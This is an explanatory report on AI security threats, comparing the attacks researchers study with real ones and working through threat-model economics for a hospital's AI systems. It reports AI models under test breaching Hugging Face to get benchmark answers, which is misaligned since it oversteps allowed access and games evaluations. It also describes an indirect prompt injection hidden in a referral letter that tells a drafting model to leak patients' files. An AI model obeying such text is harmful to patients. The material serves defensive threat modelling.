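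This would give a criminal group in OC3 the staff of an OC4 operation, but not everything else a state has. AI tools do least to replace a government's ability to intercept communications, protect its hackers from arrest and send people into buildings. They help most with attacks that consist mainly of reading code, testing passwords and searching networks, as TeamPCP's did. The computing may also cost attackers little, since they can run the tools on stolen accounts like those that LLMjackers resell.

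AI tools have since become more independent. Google Threat Intelligence Group described a move "from prompting to autonomy" in September 2026 and reported in November that activity by AI agents had crossed "a significant threshold". A developer that set its security level by the size of the groups it expected to face in 2024 should therefore check whether those groups can now do more. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws, but an attacker needs only one unprotected route to the developer's weights.

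In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested breached Hugging Face to get the answers to a benchmark, so an attacker need not have a human motive. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers also plan for AI systems that attack the computers they run on. Like an employee, such a system would already be inside some of the defenses meant to keep outsiders away.

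### How much security is worth slower research?

RAND's interviewees largely accepted its lists for the basic levels, SL1 and SL2, but disagreed about how many people should be able to reach the weights. Some said that a developer could not protect the weights without cutting access to the low tens of people, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave. The most extreme views were that SL3 would stop every attacker and that nothing would seriously hinder a leading state.

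Research methods are more burdensome to protect, because the developer has to restrict people as well as files. At the highest level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would bar researchers from working remotely, restrict their travel and perhaps house them on site. Nobody could work in more than one of the most secret areas. This conflicts with how AI research often works, since a useful idea may come from someone who knows about both training data and chips. Some of the best researchers might also leave for a company with fewer rules.

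The 20 experts at their workshop generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether it was worth the price for a particular company.

Suppose strict measures would cut the yearly chance of theft from 20 to 5 percent, and a theft would make the developer lose a six-month lead. The measures would save the developer an average of 0.9 months a year. If they slowed research by more than 7.5 percent, the developer would lose more time than it saved. But if a theft would also do three times as much harm to everyone else as to the developer, the measures would be worth a slowdown of up to 30 percent to society as a whole. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore tend to invest too little in security, even if it judges the threat correctly.

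This is the main argument for public money. Gekker and colleagues want governments to help pay for protection that companies cannot justify commercially and to share secret intelligence about attackers. The leaders they consulted gave top priority to a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Deterrence would raise L, which a company can hardly do against a foreign government. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers and could profit from some of the recommendations. The paper discloses this, and RAND asked its reviewers to look for bias.

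In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues for a US national programme to make SL5 possible before anyone knows whether developers will need it. New buildings, vetted staff and trustworthy hardware take years to arrange, so waiting could leave SL5 unavailable when it is needed. The case for preparing is stronger than the case for imposing SL5 on every developer now, because much of the burden on research comes from working under the rules.

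A developer can also protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that guards its weights at level 4 but its research methods at level 2. Its researchers could still talk freely and use the model through a controlled interface, but few could copy the weights. A foreign government might still learn how the company trains its models, but it would have to pay for its own training run.

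## Do the attacks that researchers study match the attacks that happen?

Developers need to know which attacks to expect before they can choose a sensible level of protection. Much of what is known about attacks on models comes from researchers, who mostly attack their own models. Critics, many of them researchers in the same field, argue that the attackers assumed in research papers know too much, accept limits that no criminal would accept, and overlook easier ways to get what they want.

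### Who needs a change that nobody can see?

In a typical paper on evasion, the attacker receives a random picture that the model classifies correctly and may change it only slightly. Papernot and colleagues, for example, attacked handwritten digits this way, with ε limiting the change to each pixel. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues found that well over fifty papers shared roughly these rules. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need the change to be invisible, and could not find a convincing one. Most attackers they could think of had more freedom than these rules allow.

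| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so that nobody can tell | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Anything that looks genuine | A disguise that must fool a camera without alarming the guards |
| Anything that does a certain job | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face held up to a stolen phone |

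Someone streaming a boxing match without permission has to get past software that compares the stream with the original. Cropping the picture or filming a television screen may be enough, and viewers who pay nothing will put up with the worse picture.

Papers on evasion often give the example of a stop sign with subtle marks that make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Designers of self-driving cars need a safeguard against missing signs anyway, because wind can blow signs down.

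The limit on how much each pixel can change is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole picture by one pixel is hard to see but counts as a large change.

Gilmer and colleagues exempted some older research on spam, malware and network intrusion from this criticism. Nightshade comes closer to needing subtle changes, because artists want their pictures to look right to visitors. But it poisons training data instead of fooling a finished model, and some artists might accept a faint texture on their pictures.

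### What attackers did to a phishing detector

Papernot and colleagues used a gradient to decide how to change each pixel. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues asked whether criminals do the same. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that involved gradients.

A security company then gave them data from a deep-learning model it used to detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the model gave uncertain results for 9,000 pages, and experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been common knowledge for decades.

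These results are good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients, because the researchers examined only pages that the model classified with low confidence. An attacker who used gradients could push a page well past the boundary between "phishing" and "harmless". The model would then classify the page as harmless with high confidence, and the experts would never see it.

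The second case study was Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that rely on volume, including repeated queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system also delays its response, so spammers may not learn which layer caught them or whether a model was involved. It therefore doesn't provide the clear answer to every query that is needed for attacks that rely on labels alone.

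The third was a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit. The third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than a special algorithm. The winners' 288 fewer queries would have saved them 14 cents at Google's minimum price in 2016. The third-placed team's approach would probably be cheaper for a criminal who pays skilled people by the hour.

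Research papers rarely count this cost. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found 88 about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Three gave a cost in dollars, and none included people's time. In a tweet they quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said the expensive part for criminals is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no shared feature that would reveal them.

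Attackers have even less knowledge and control when they target a network intrusion detector. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot see the detector's weights and are not supposed to be able to query it. The measurements the detector uses also depend on one another, so an attacker can't freely change one of them. The most practical attacks are blind changes that require no knowledge of the model.

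Evasion without gradients is still a real problem. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues) notes that phishing pages built to evade detectors appear outside the laboratory. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) tested easy, realistic changes to phishing pages and found that they reduced some detectors' performance by 3 to 10 percent and left others unaffected. A scammer who sends out thousands of pages could profit from a drop of that size.

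### What 271 practitioners let outsiders reach

A few case studies cannot show how many companies are exposed to each attack. Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues therefore surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions, and each person answered it about one project. The researchers mainly asked what an outsider could see or change in the project, rather than whether anyone had attacked it. They then compared the answers with what the six most studied attacks require.

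A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes a model misbehave only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Attribute inference uses a model's weights to learn a general property of its training data, such as the share of women in it.

| Attack | What the outsider must reach | Share of respondents who allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
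| Evasion with white-box access | Weights and inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion with query access | Inputs | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | Weights | 4.8% |

Each of the six attacks was possible against at least one respondent, but a quarter of respondents gave outsiders no access to the data, the model, its inputs or its outputs.

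The second finding was that researchers tend to assume attackers have more access than they do in practice. The survey shows this most clearly for the number of queries. Grosse and colleagues compared the query limits that respondents reported with the number of queries that 11 evasion attacks and 40 extraction attacks require.

| Queries | Evasion papers that need this many | Extraction papers that need this many | Respondents who allow this many |
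|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| No limit | – | – | 15.6% |

The other 19.1 percent did not answer. Most attacks need between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only about 12 percent of respondents set a limit in that range. Companies tend to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number.

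A company with no query limit is open to all 51 attacks, so the mismatch matters less than it first appears. An attack that needs 100,000 queries would work within the limits of about 17 percent of respondents, and one that needs fewer than 100 would work within the limits of 29 to 44 percent, depending on the exact number. Cutting the number of queries might therefore double or triple the number of possible victims, but attacks that need many queries can already work against some companies.

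Of 16 poisoning papers, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10 to 30 percent of the training data, and the other three assumed more. About 30 percent of respondents took no training data from public sources, and another 20 percent took less than a tenth. Even where most of the data is public, someone who posts on the web controls little of it. But the attacks in 12 of 32 backdoor papers needed less than a tenth of the data, and Nightshade needed only a tiny fraction. Nearly half of respondents adapted a model made by someone else, so a backdoor could come with that model without the attacker touching their data.

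The survey probably understates exposure for companies that sell access to their models. It grouped clients with employees, and the figures above count only access by third parties. A firm whose registered customers can send unlimited queries may have answered that outsiders can send none, although paying customers carry out most of the extraction attacks in this field. Respondents could also report only the routes they knew about. The shares are rough because respondents were mostly in Europe and North America and the researchers found them through social media and personal contacts. The margin of error was about 6 percentage points, not counting any bias from this sampling.

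### What companies worry about

In 2020 Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations in 11 industries about their security concerns and preparations. Only six were ready to assign staff to making their models harder to fool. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, contrasted more than 2,300 research papers from six years with a survey in which almost 90 percent of organisations said they were not equipped to protect their models. That survey may be Kumar's interviews, since 25 of 28 is 89 percent, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence.

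A company with no staff for the problem may have judged the threat to be small, or may never have considered it. The second seems common. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) describes a study in which nearly two thirds of practitioners called security important, but 24 percent had not heard of any of the usual kinds of attack. The paper also reports that researchers study evasion most, whereas practitioners worry more about poisoning and theft. According to the access figures in the survey, practitioners are right to worry about theft, but far fewer of them are directly exposed to poisoning than to evasion.

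A more recent study is too small to support firm conclusions. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a cybersecurity conference. Five had come across security flaws in machine-learning projects. Respondents with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. The two results for security had p-values of 0.017 and 0.035, but the researchers tested six such relationships, and a standard correction for that would require a p-value below about 0.008. With so few respondents, either result could easily be due to chance.

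### When is a robust model worth its price?

A robust model is hard for an attacker to fool. The usual way to build one is to train it on altered inputs, as Papernot and colleagues did with digits. This can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most companies would lose more from those mistakes than from attacks.

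Suppose a bank's fraud detector classifies ordinary payments with 95 percent accuracy, and 100 of the 10,000 payments it checks are attacks designed to evade it. If every attack succeeds, the detector makes 495 errors on the other 9,900 payments and 100 on the attacks, for a total of 595. A robust detector that is equally accurate on attacks and ordinary payments would make the same number of errors at 94.05 percent accuracy. The bank therefore gets fewer errors from the robust detector only if robustness lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points.

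That assumes a missed attack costs no more than an ordinary mistake. More generally, the two models break even when

k·a·(A − z) = (1 − a)·z

where A is the ordinary model's accuracy, z is the accuracy lost by making it robust, a is the share of inputs that are attacks, and k is the cost of a successful attack relative to an ordinary mistake. The left side is what robustness saves and the right side is what it costs, leaving out the extra training.

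If a successful attack costs the bank ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the bank could accept a loss of 8.7 points. If only one payment in 10,000 is an attack, it could accept less than a tenth of a point, even at that cost. The decision depends almost entirely on the share of payments that are attacks (a) and the relative cost of a successful one (k). Raff and colleagues suggest having people check a random sample of the model's decisions to put an upper limit on a. If 3,000 checks find no attacks, the bank can be about 95 percent confident that attacks make up less than 0.1 percent of its payments, provided its staff would recognise one.

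Many model owners can use cheaper defenses. They can retrain a model often, so that an attack stops working before the attacker profits, or require a credit card before accepting queries. They can also digitally sign each training example and its label, which would reveal later tampering but not examples that were poisoned from the start. The tax platform in Shanghai could have asked for a fingerprint or in-person registration. Each of these measures has drawbacks, and requiring a credit card would be a weak barrier to copiers who allegedly ran tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts.

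Raff and colleagues still recommend robust models in some cases, such as products that customers install on their own computers, where anyone can take them apart. Researchers did this to the antivirus company Cylance's product and extracted a list of exceptions that its detector used to prevent false alarms. Malicious files passed as harmless once they contained text from the list. Robust models also make sense after a break-in has exposed the training data or weights, and for governments, banks and companies whose models many others build on. Raff and colleagues advise everyone else to plan for robustness in the long run, because better security elsewhere will eventually make fooling the model the easiest attack.

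Their ratings of other threats now look less accurate. They considered it largely pointless to copy a model through queries, because the copy is never better than the original and the thief could build a model instead. For example, they doubted that anyone would copy a translation service with more than 100 languages, since it has about 5,000 language pairs. But someone who already has a model can copy just the skills it lacks. In 2026, American companies accused their Chinese rivals of doing this over tens of millions of exchanges.

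### Why study attacks that nobody has seen?

Defenders of worst-case research reply that it finds flaws before attackers do. The standard example is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). A leading conference had accepted nine papers with new defences against evasion that year, and the paper showed how to get past seven of them. These defences made gradients hard to compute but left the underlying weakness in place. Similarly, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to research rather than a criminal attack, after Carlini and colleagues showed how to recover a model's last layer.

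White-box experiments also set an upper limit on what weaker attackers can do. An attacker who knows a model's weights can do everything that one without them can, so a defence that truly stops the stronger attacker will also stop the weaker one. Gilmer and colleagues use this to spot faulty experiments. If a defence appears to work better against attackers who know more, the testers must have missed something. But the limit can be far above the real risk. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attacks succeeded 100 percent of the time with full knowledge and at most 33 percent with realistic, imperfect knowledge.

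For the same reason, it may not matter much whether real attackers compute gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the ones that work best. An attacker who computes gradients follows nearly the same procedure but needs fewer attempts to find the changes that matter.

White-box access is also more common than the survey's 4.1 percent suggests. When a company adapts a model that anyone can download, an attacker can test attacks on the original. Those attacks may not work on the company's version, which has somewhat different weights, but the attacker doesn't have to train a substitute from scratch.

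Some attacks described in papers later appeared in business. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues described a customer who copies a model to avoid paying for it, and a decade later companies were accusing each other of doing so on an industrial scale. The people who bypassed Cylance's detector rediscovered the trick of adding innocent words to spam, which Lowd and Meek had studied in 2005. In both cases, researchers had correctly predicted what attackers would want. They predicted the method less well, since the copiers mostly collected a model's answers and trained on them, without solving for its weights or searching for clever queries.

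Difficult attacks can also become cheaper. The phishing contest suggests that skilled people's time accounts for much of an attack's cost, and AI tools now do some of that work. Attacks that were too laborious for criminals in 2023 may therefore soon become practical.

Even critics of worst-case research value it as science, because a model's strange mistakes show what it has learned. Carlini (2021) urged researchers to attack real systems and look for little-studied assumptions that hold in practice. In malware detection, for example, the attacker gets almost no queries and does not know which features of a file the detector measures.

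### Who records attacks, and what they miss

The argument for ordinary security relies on sophisticated attacks being rare, so it depends on accurate records of attacks. Many attacks leave no sign that they were attacks. A spam message designed to fool a filter looks much like one that gets through by luck. An investigator would probably need the attacker's computer to prove that the attacker used a gradient. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients and call for research into how to detect this afterwards.

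Owners don't seem to know how many attacks they are missing. Grosse and colleagues asked respondents to rate, on a scale of 1 to 100, how easily they would detect an attack. The answers clustered around 50 and were so uninformative that the researchers left them out.

Theft of computing is much easier to notice than poisoning or evasion because the victim gets a bill. This alone would make LLMjacking prominent in any count of attacks, even if the other two were just as common. Victims may also keep quiet to protect their reputation, and security companies have a reason to publicise the attacks that their products can stop.

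CrowdStrike's figures for July 2025 to June 2026 show how hard such data can be to interpret. The company classified what it observed using MITRE ATLAS. Business Standard reports that techniques for gaining access to models made up 16 percent of the ATLAS techniques observed, and techniques for causing damage made up 8 percent. These are shares of techniques, not of attacks or victims. One intruder may use ten techniques against one company, so 16 percent could represent a handful of break-ins or thousands. CrowdStrike also sees mainly its own customers' computers and cloud accounts, where it can spot a stolen key but not a poisoned web page. (Its report of an 89 percent rise in "AI-enabled" activity in 2025 is about attackers who use AI, whatever their target.)

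The cases in ATLAS are also a poor measure of how often attacks happen, because the catalogue combines real attacks with demonstrations by researchers and professional testers. Raff and colleagues examined eight supposedly real-world cases, most of them from ATLAS. Three were academic experiments, including a hat with a printed patch that confuses face recognition but would probably draw a guard's attention. Three were flaws reported to the owner, with no confirmed criminal use. One was Google's disputed accusation in 2011 that Microsoft's search engine was copying its results. Only the eighth, the tax fraud in Shanghai, was clearly a crime.

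They had left out manual attacks, such as the corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. With Tay included, there would be two malicious cases among nine. The definition matters even more for attacks on the software around a model. In late 2022, for example, attackers uploaded a malicious package to PyPI called torchtriton, the same name as a component of PyTorch. The installer chose the public version by default, and the package copied usernames and files from the computers of people building models. Smith and Ingram count this as an attack on the AI supply chain, but the attackers needed no knowledge of machine learning and may not have cared what the victims were building.

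The number of attacks on record depends on what is counted. Almost none used gradients, but thousands of intrusions involved a model or its software, and ordinary security measures could have prevented most of those. A more useful record would list, for each case, what the attacker wanted, what access they had, whether they had to fool a model to succeed, and how the victim found out. Insurers and cloud providers probably hold much of this information already, but they have little reason to publish it.

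## How would one write a threat model for a cloud deployment now?

An organisation can't tell from records of past attacks which attack to expect next, so it has to make its own estimates. Suppose a hospital group has trained a triage model that gives each brain scan an urgency score, and radiologists read the highest-scoring scans first. The model runs on rented cloud machines, and 30 partner clinics send it their own scans through an API. The group's radiologists also read the clinics' scans. They dictate short notes, and a language model hosted by another company turns the notes and the patient's earlier documents into a draft report, which a radiologist corrects and signs.

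### What does the group have to protect?

Security engineers usually start with a diagram of where data goes. The book chapter *AI Threats* (No Starch Press) works through two diagrams, one for users who reach a model only through its API and one for staff who can reach the training and production systems. In the API diagram, the model and its databases are in the most trusted zone because the owner controls them. On a rented cloud, the provider's staff share that control, so the hospital group should draw a boundary around the rented machines too. It needs another around the language-model company, which receives patients' documents.

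The group can then list its assets and ask who would want each one.

| Asset | Attacker and motive | Route | Existing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Extortion group, for a ransom | Stolen staff password | Alerts about logins from abroad |
| Access to the language model | Reseller, to sell it cheaply | Key left in public code | Monthly spending alert |
| Scans on rented machines | Provider's technician, to sell them | Copies them during maintenance | Encrypted storage; the provider's staff checks |
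| The triage model's abilities | Rival company, to save development costs | Queries through a partner clinic's account | 500 queries a day per clinic |
| The triage model's weights | The same rival | Pays an engineer for the file | Only six engineers can read it |
| Correct urgency scores | Partner clinic, to get its patients seen sooner | Alters its scans | Radiologists read every scan eventually |

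Most of these routes are ordinary theft, which fits what investigators know about attackers who target hospitals. In *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026) studied 44 hacking groups, malware families and campaigns that had targeted healthcare. Twelve of them used valid accounts, which makes their activity look like normal work in the logs. The researchers argue that the same attackers can reach hospitals' AI systems with the same techniques, but they infer this by matching entries in two catalogues, not by studying attacks on hospital AI. They also argue that existing threat models for medical AI rest mostly on laboratory demonstrations.

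### Which of these attacks would pay?

The group can now estimate the terms of the rule that p·G must exceed C + q·L. The numbers below are invented. The rival's gain of $100,000 assumes that it would otherwise pay radiologists $5 per scan to label 20,000 scans. At 500 queries a day, the rival could get those labels from the API in 40 days.

| Attacker and route | p·G | C + q·L | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
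| Extortion group, stolen password | 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 300,000 | 60,000 + 0.02 × 500,000 = 70,000 | 230,000 |
| Reseller, stolen key | 0.5 × 4,000 = 2,000 | 500 + 0.01 × 50,000 = 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rival, queries through a clinic | 0.5 × 100,000 = 50,000 | 30,000 + 0.2 × 150,000 = 60,000 | −10,000 |
| Provider's technician, copied scans | 0.6 × 100,000 = 60,000 | 5,000 + 0.2 × 500,000 = 105,000 | −45,000 |
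| Rival, paid engineer | 0.8 × 100,000 = 80,000 | 60,000 + 0.3 × 400,000 = 180,000 | −100,000 |

The table doesn't include the clinic that alters its scans, because it would be much easier for the clinic to phone the radiologists and say that the patient is getting worse.

Rough estimates are enough to rank the stolen password first. The extortion group would profit on average if its chance of success were above 7 percent, so the 30 percent estimate could be far too high without changing the ranking. The estimates also help in choosing what to fix. If a second login step, such as a physical key, cut the chance of success to 5 percent, the group would lose an average of $20,000 on the attack.

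The surplus measures how tempting an attack is, but not how often it will happen or how much damage it will do. A reseller who expects a surplus of only $1,000 from each victim can use a program to look for thousands of victims. The hospital group might get a bill for $200,000, or 50 times what the reseller took in. Breier and colleagues also separate the immediate impact of an attack from its later costs, such as lost business, lawsuits and fines, which can be enormous in healthcare. Rahi and colleagues put the cost of the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims in the United States, at $2.4 billion. A spending limit on the language model costs almost nothing, so the group should set one straight away, even though the reseller's surplus is tiny.

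### How the ranking changes

Suppose the hospital group moves the triage model and its scans to machines in one of its hospitals, but keeps using the hosted language model. The provider's technician is no longer a threat, but the hospital's own technicians can now reach the weights, and the hospital keeps poorer logs than the cloud provider did. If the rival can find someone who will copy the file for $20,000, with a 10 percent chance of getting caught, paying an insider changes from a loss of $100,000 to a profit of $20,000. The extortion group's chance of success also rises, say to 40 percent, because the new server shares a network with old medical equipment. If the hospital guarded its machines better than the provider does, the move would make both attacks harder instead.

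Suppose the model stays in the cloud but becomes the most accurate of its kind, so that a copy would be worth $1 million to the rival. Both of the rival's routes, paying the engineer and querying the API, become more profitable than extortion. Paying the engineer is the better route only if the engineer asks for less than $240,000. The technician could now sell the weights along with the scans, which might raise his or her gain to $400,000.

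In the last change, the model is again worth only $100,000 to the rival, but the group lets the drafting model act in the records system. It can now book follow-up scans, open patients' files and send documents to other clinics. This gives the extortion group another way to attack, by hiding instructions in a referral letter.

| Surplus, with rank in brackets | Original | Own machines | Valuable model | Drafting model can act |
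|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion group, stolen password | 230,000 (1) | 330,000 (1) | 230,000 (3) | 230,000 (2) |
| Reseller, stolen key | 1,000 (2) | 1,000 (3) | 1,000 (5) | 1,000 (3) |
| Rival, queries through a clinic | −10,000 (3) | −10,000 (4) | 440,000 (2) | −10,000 (4) |
| Provider's technician | −45,000 (4) | No longer possible | 135,000 (4) | −45,000 (5) |
| Rival, paid insider | −100,000 (5) | 20,000 (2) | 620,000 (1) | −100,000 (6) |
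| Extortion group, hidden instructions | – | – | – | 315,000 (1) |

### Instructions hidden in a referral letter

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by adding instructions to the text the model reads. The attacker can type them in directly or, in indirect prompt injection, put them in a web page, email or document that the model will read while working for someone else. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the victim of an indirect attack is often the model's user.

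The extortion group could send the hospital a referral letter containing a line of white text on a white background. The line might instruct the drafting model to attach the files of the last 500 patients to its reply. A receptionist who opened the letter would see nothing odd, but the model would read the hidden line. Attackers can also encode the instructions, or use a short hidden line to send the model to a web page that contains the rest of them.

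People could send such letters before the change too. A patient with an insurance claim might have hidden an instruction in one to describe an injury as severe. But the model could only write a draft, and a radiologist would compare it with the scan before signing. Once the model can send files, an attack may succeed before anyone reads the draft.

Suppose each letter works 2 percent of the time and the attackers send 20. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 percent. With a possible ransom of $1 million, p·G is $330,000. Writing letters is cheap, so C + q·L might be only $15,000, which leaves the surplus of $315,000 shown in the table.

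The group could buy software that detects hidden instructions. If this halved each letter's success rate to 1 percent, the attackers would still have an 18 percent chance of success overall and a surplus of about $167,000. To make the attack unprofitable, the software would have to let fewer than one letter in about 1,300 succeed. Vassilev and colleagues say that current defences do not fully protect against these attacks, and suggest designing systems on the assumption that injection is possible.

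Limiting what the model can reach is more effective. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, Brauchler (2024) recommends treating a language model as a possible attacker and denying it access to anything an outsider should not have. If the drafting model could open only the file of the patient whose report it was writing, a successful letter might be worth $1,000 to the attackers instead of $1 million. The attack would then lose money even if half of the 20 letters worked.

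The group could also use two models with different permissions. The first would read letters but be unable to act. It would pass only fixed items, such as a date or a symptom from a list, to a second model that could act. The second model would never see the attacker's text, but would also miss useful details that did not fit the list. Alternatively, a person could approve every outgoing document. This would take up some of the time the model was meant to save, and a busy person may approve documents without reading them.

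Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked rules for what AI agents may do third in importance among priorities for AI security. One author co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, as the paper discloses. But the hospital example gives an independent reason to take the ranking seriously, because a single new permission created the group's most profitable attack without any change to either model's weights.

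### What do the published guides add?

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues helps the group find attacks it has missed. It treats predictive models, such as the triage model, separately from generative ones, such as the drafting model. It sorts attacks by the stage of the model's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive models it lists six capabilities, including query access and control of source code. From the first, the group should see that an attacker could send scans designed to take as long as possible to process, so that urgent ones wait. From the second, it should see that an attacker could plant a backdoor through the training software without touching a scan.

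Four of the five attacks that the group first estimated are largely outside the taxonomy, because they rely on a password, a key, a technician or a bribe. Vassilev and colleagues also say that the taxonomy "deliberately leaves aside" how an organisation should decide what to do about the listed attacks.

MITRE ATLAS covers more of the steps in an attack. MITRE (2026) organises it into 16 tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each step, and lists techniques for achieving them. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The other two, gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, are specific to AI.

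The group can use ATLAS to break the rival's copying into steps. The rival might read the hospital researchers' papers to learn how the triage model works, download a similar public model, get access through a clinic's account, and train its copy on the answers. The group could intervene at each step, for example by leaving some details out of its papers or checking why a small clinic sends 500 scans every day.

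According to the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), ATLAS is based on documented attacks rather than anticipated ones, and does not prescribe controls. It lists mitigations, but the deployment's owner has to decide which are worth paying for. The report also found gaps in ATLAS's coverage of AI agents. MITRE has since expanded that coverage, as Cunningham and Dotter (2026) describe in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*.

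Neither guide ranks the attacks. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) tries to, with a severity score. Eight experts compared factors two at a time, for example judging which of two kinds of access is harder for an attacker to get, and by how much. The paper turns their answers into weights and uses them to score 21 attack techniques. The experts' agreement was strong, at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this doesn't show that their judgments were correct.

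Evasion and model extraction attacks that need only query access scored among the most severe because they require so little of the attacker. Poisoning scored fairly low because the attacker must be able to change the training data. The score doesn't include motive, so it would put fooling the triage model near the top of the hospital group's list, even though the only attacker with a clear reason to do that can get the same result with a telephone call.

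Bitton and colleagues also extended a program that draws attack graphs, which may be more useful to the group than the score. An attack graph shows how one break-in makes another possible. A step is possible only when all of its conditions are met, and an attacker needs just one complete path to the goal. Suppose a stolen password opens a storage server, and the triage model retrains every month on scans from that server. An ordinary security program would report that a thief could change some files. The extended program can also show that the thief could change the model, and therefore the order in which radiologists see patients. Someone has to update the graph as machines and attacks change.

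A newer method, *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), turns ATLAS into rules that a computer can check. For each technique it separates core defences from optional ones, and no number of optional defences can make up for a missing core one. It then rates how feasible the attack is and, separately, how much harm it would do. The feasibility rating doesn't measure how likely someone is to attempt the attack. Two assessors who enter the same facts should get the same result.

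### Why can't a catalogue supply likelihoods?

ATLAS gives each technique a maturity label, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines by the evidence for the technique. "Feasible" means that it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "Realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. The labels don't measure likelihood, since a technique used in one incident gets the same label as one used in a thousand.

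Estimating a likelihood also requires knowing how many organisations were exposed. Suppose 20 hospitals report that someone copied a model through their API. That is 20 percent of hospitals with such an API if there are 100 of them, but 0.2 percent if there are 10,000. Even the correct average could be wrong for the group, because the value of its model or the quality of its controls may be unusual.

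Some techniques also leave no trace that the victim could notice. One is searching journals and conference papers for information about a target. ATLAS labels it only "Feasible", though it is probably common among attackers who study a target. Rahi and colleagues found a similar gap in ATT&CK and warned defenders not to treat a lack of records about attackers' early research as a sign of low risk.

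Their own results show that such records can mislead. Techniques for getting into a system fell from 9 percent of those recorded to zero between 2017 and 2024, although intruders still have to get in. The researchers dated each technique by when the catalogue added the first attacker known to use it, and they acknowledge that attacks with fewer visible traces produce fewer entries.

The group can get better estimates from its own logs and from other hospitals. It could count how often someone tries stolen passwords on its systems, or ask its partner clinics how many of their staff have fallen for a fake login page. It will still have to guess at motives, so it should write down the reason for each number instead of just rating a risk "medium". A colleague can then challenge specific assumptions, such as the assumption that a copy would save a rival $5 a scan.

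### When should the group revise it?

According to the estimates, copying the triage model through the API becomes profitable when the model's value to a rival passes $120,000, and paying an engineer becomes profitable when it passes $225,000. So if a company offers $150,000 for a licence, the group should revise the threat model that week. It should also do so before it gives either model a new permission, connects a new partner or moves data to another supplier. Changes outside the group can matter too. For example, the language-model company might add web search to its product, which would let strangers' web pages reach the drafting model.

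New attacks are another reason to revisit the threat model. Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS now comes out monthly. It contained 112 techniques and sub-techniques in September 2025, and Rahi and colleagues counted 167 in a later version. The increase partly reflects more thorough cataloguing, so the group doesn't need to start again every month. Someone can check the new entries against the diagram to see whether any opens a route that the group had ruled out.

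Whenever the group finds that an old assumption was wrong, it should also search its past logs for anyone who had already exploited the error. Five long-running campaigns that Rahi and colleagues examined lasted 517 days on average, so an intruder could remain inside through an annual review.
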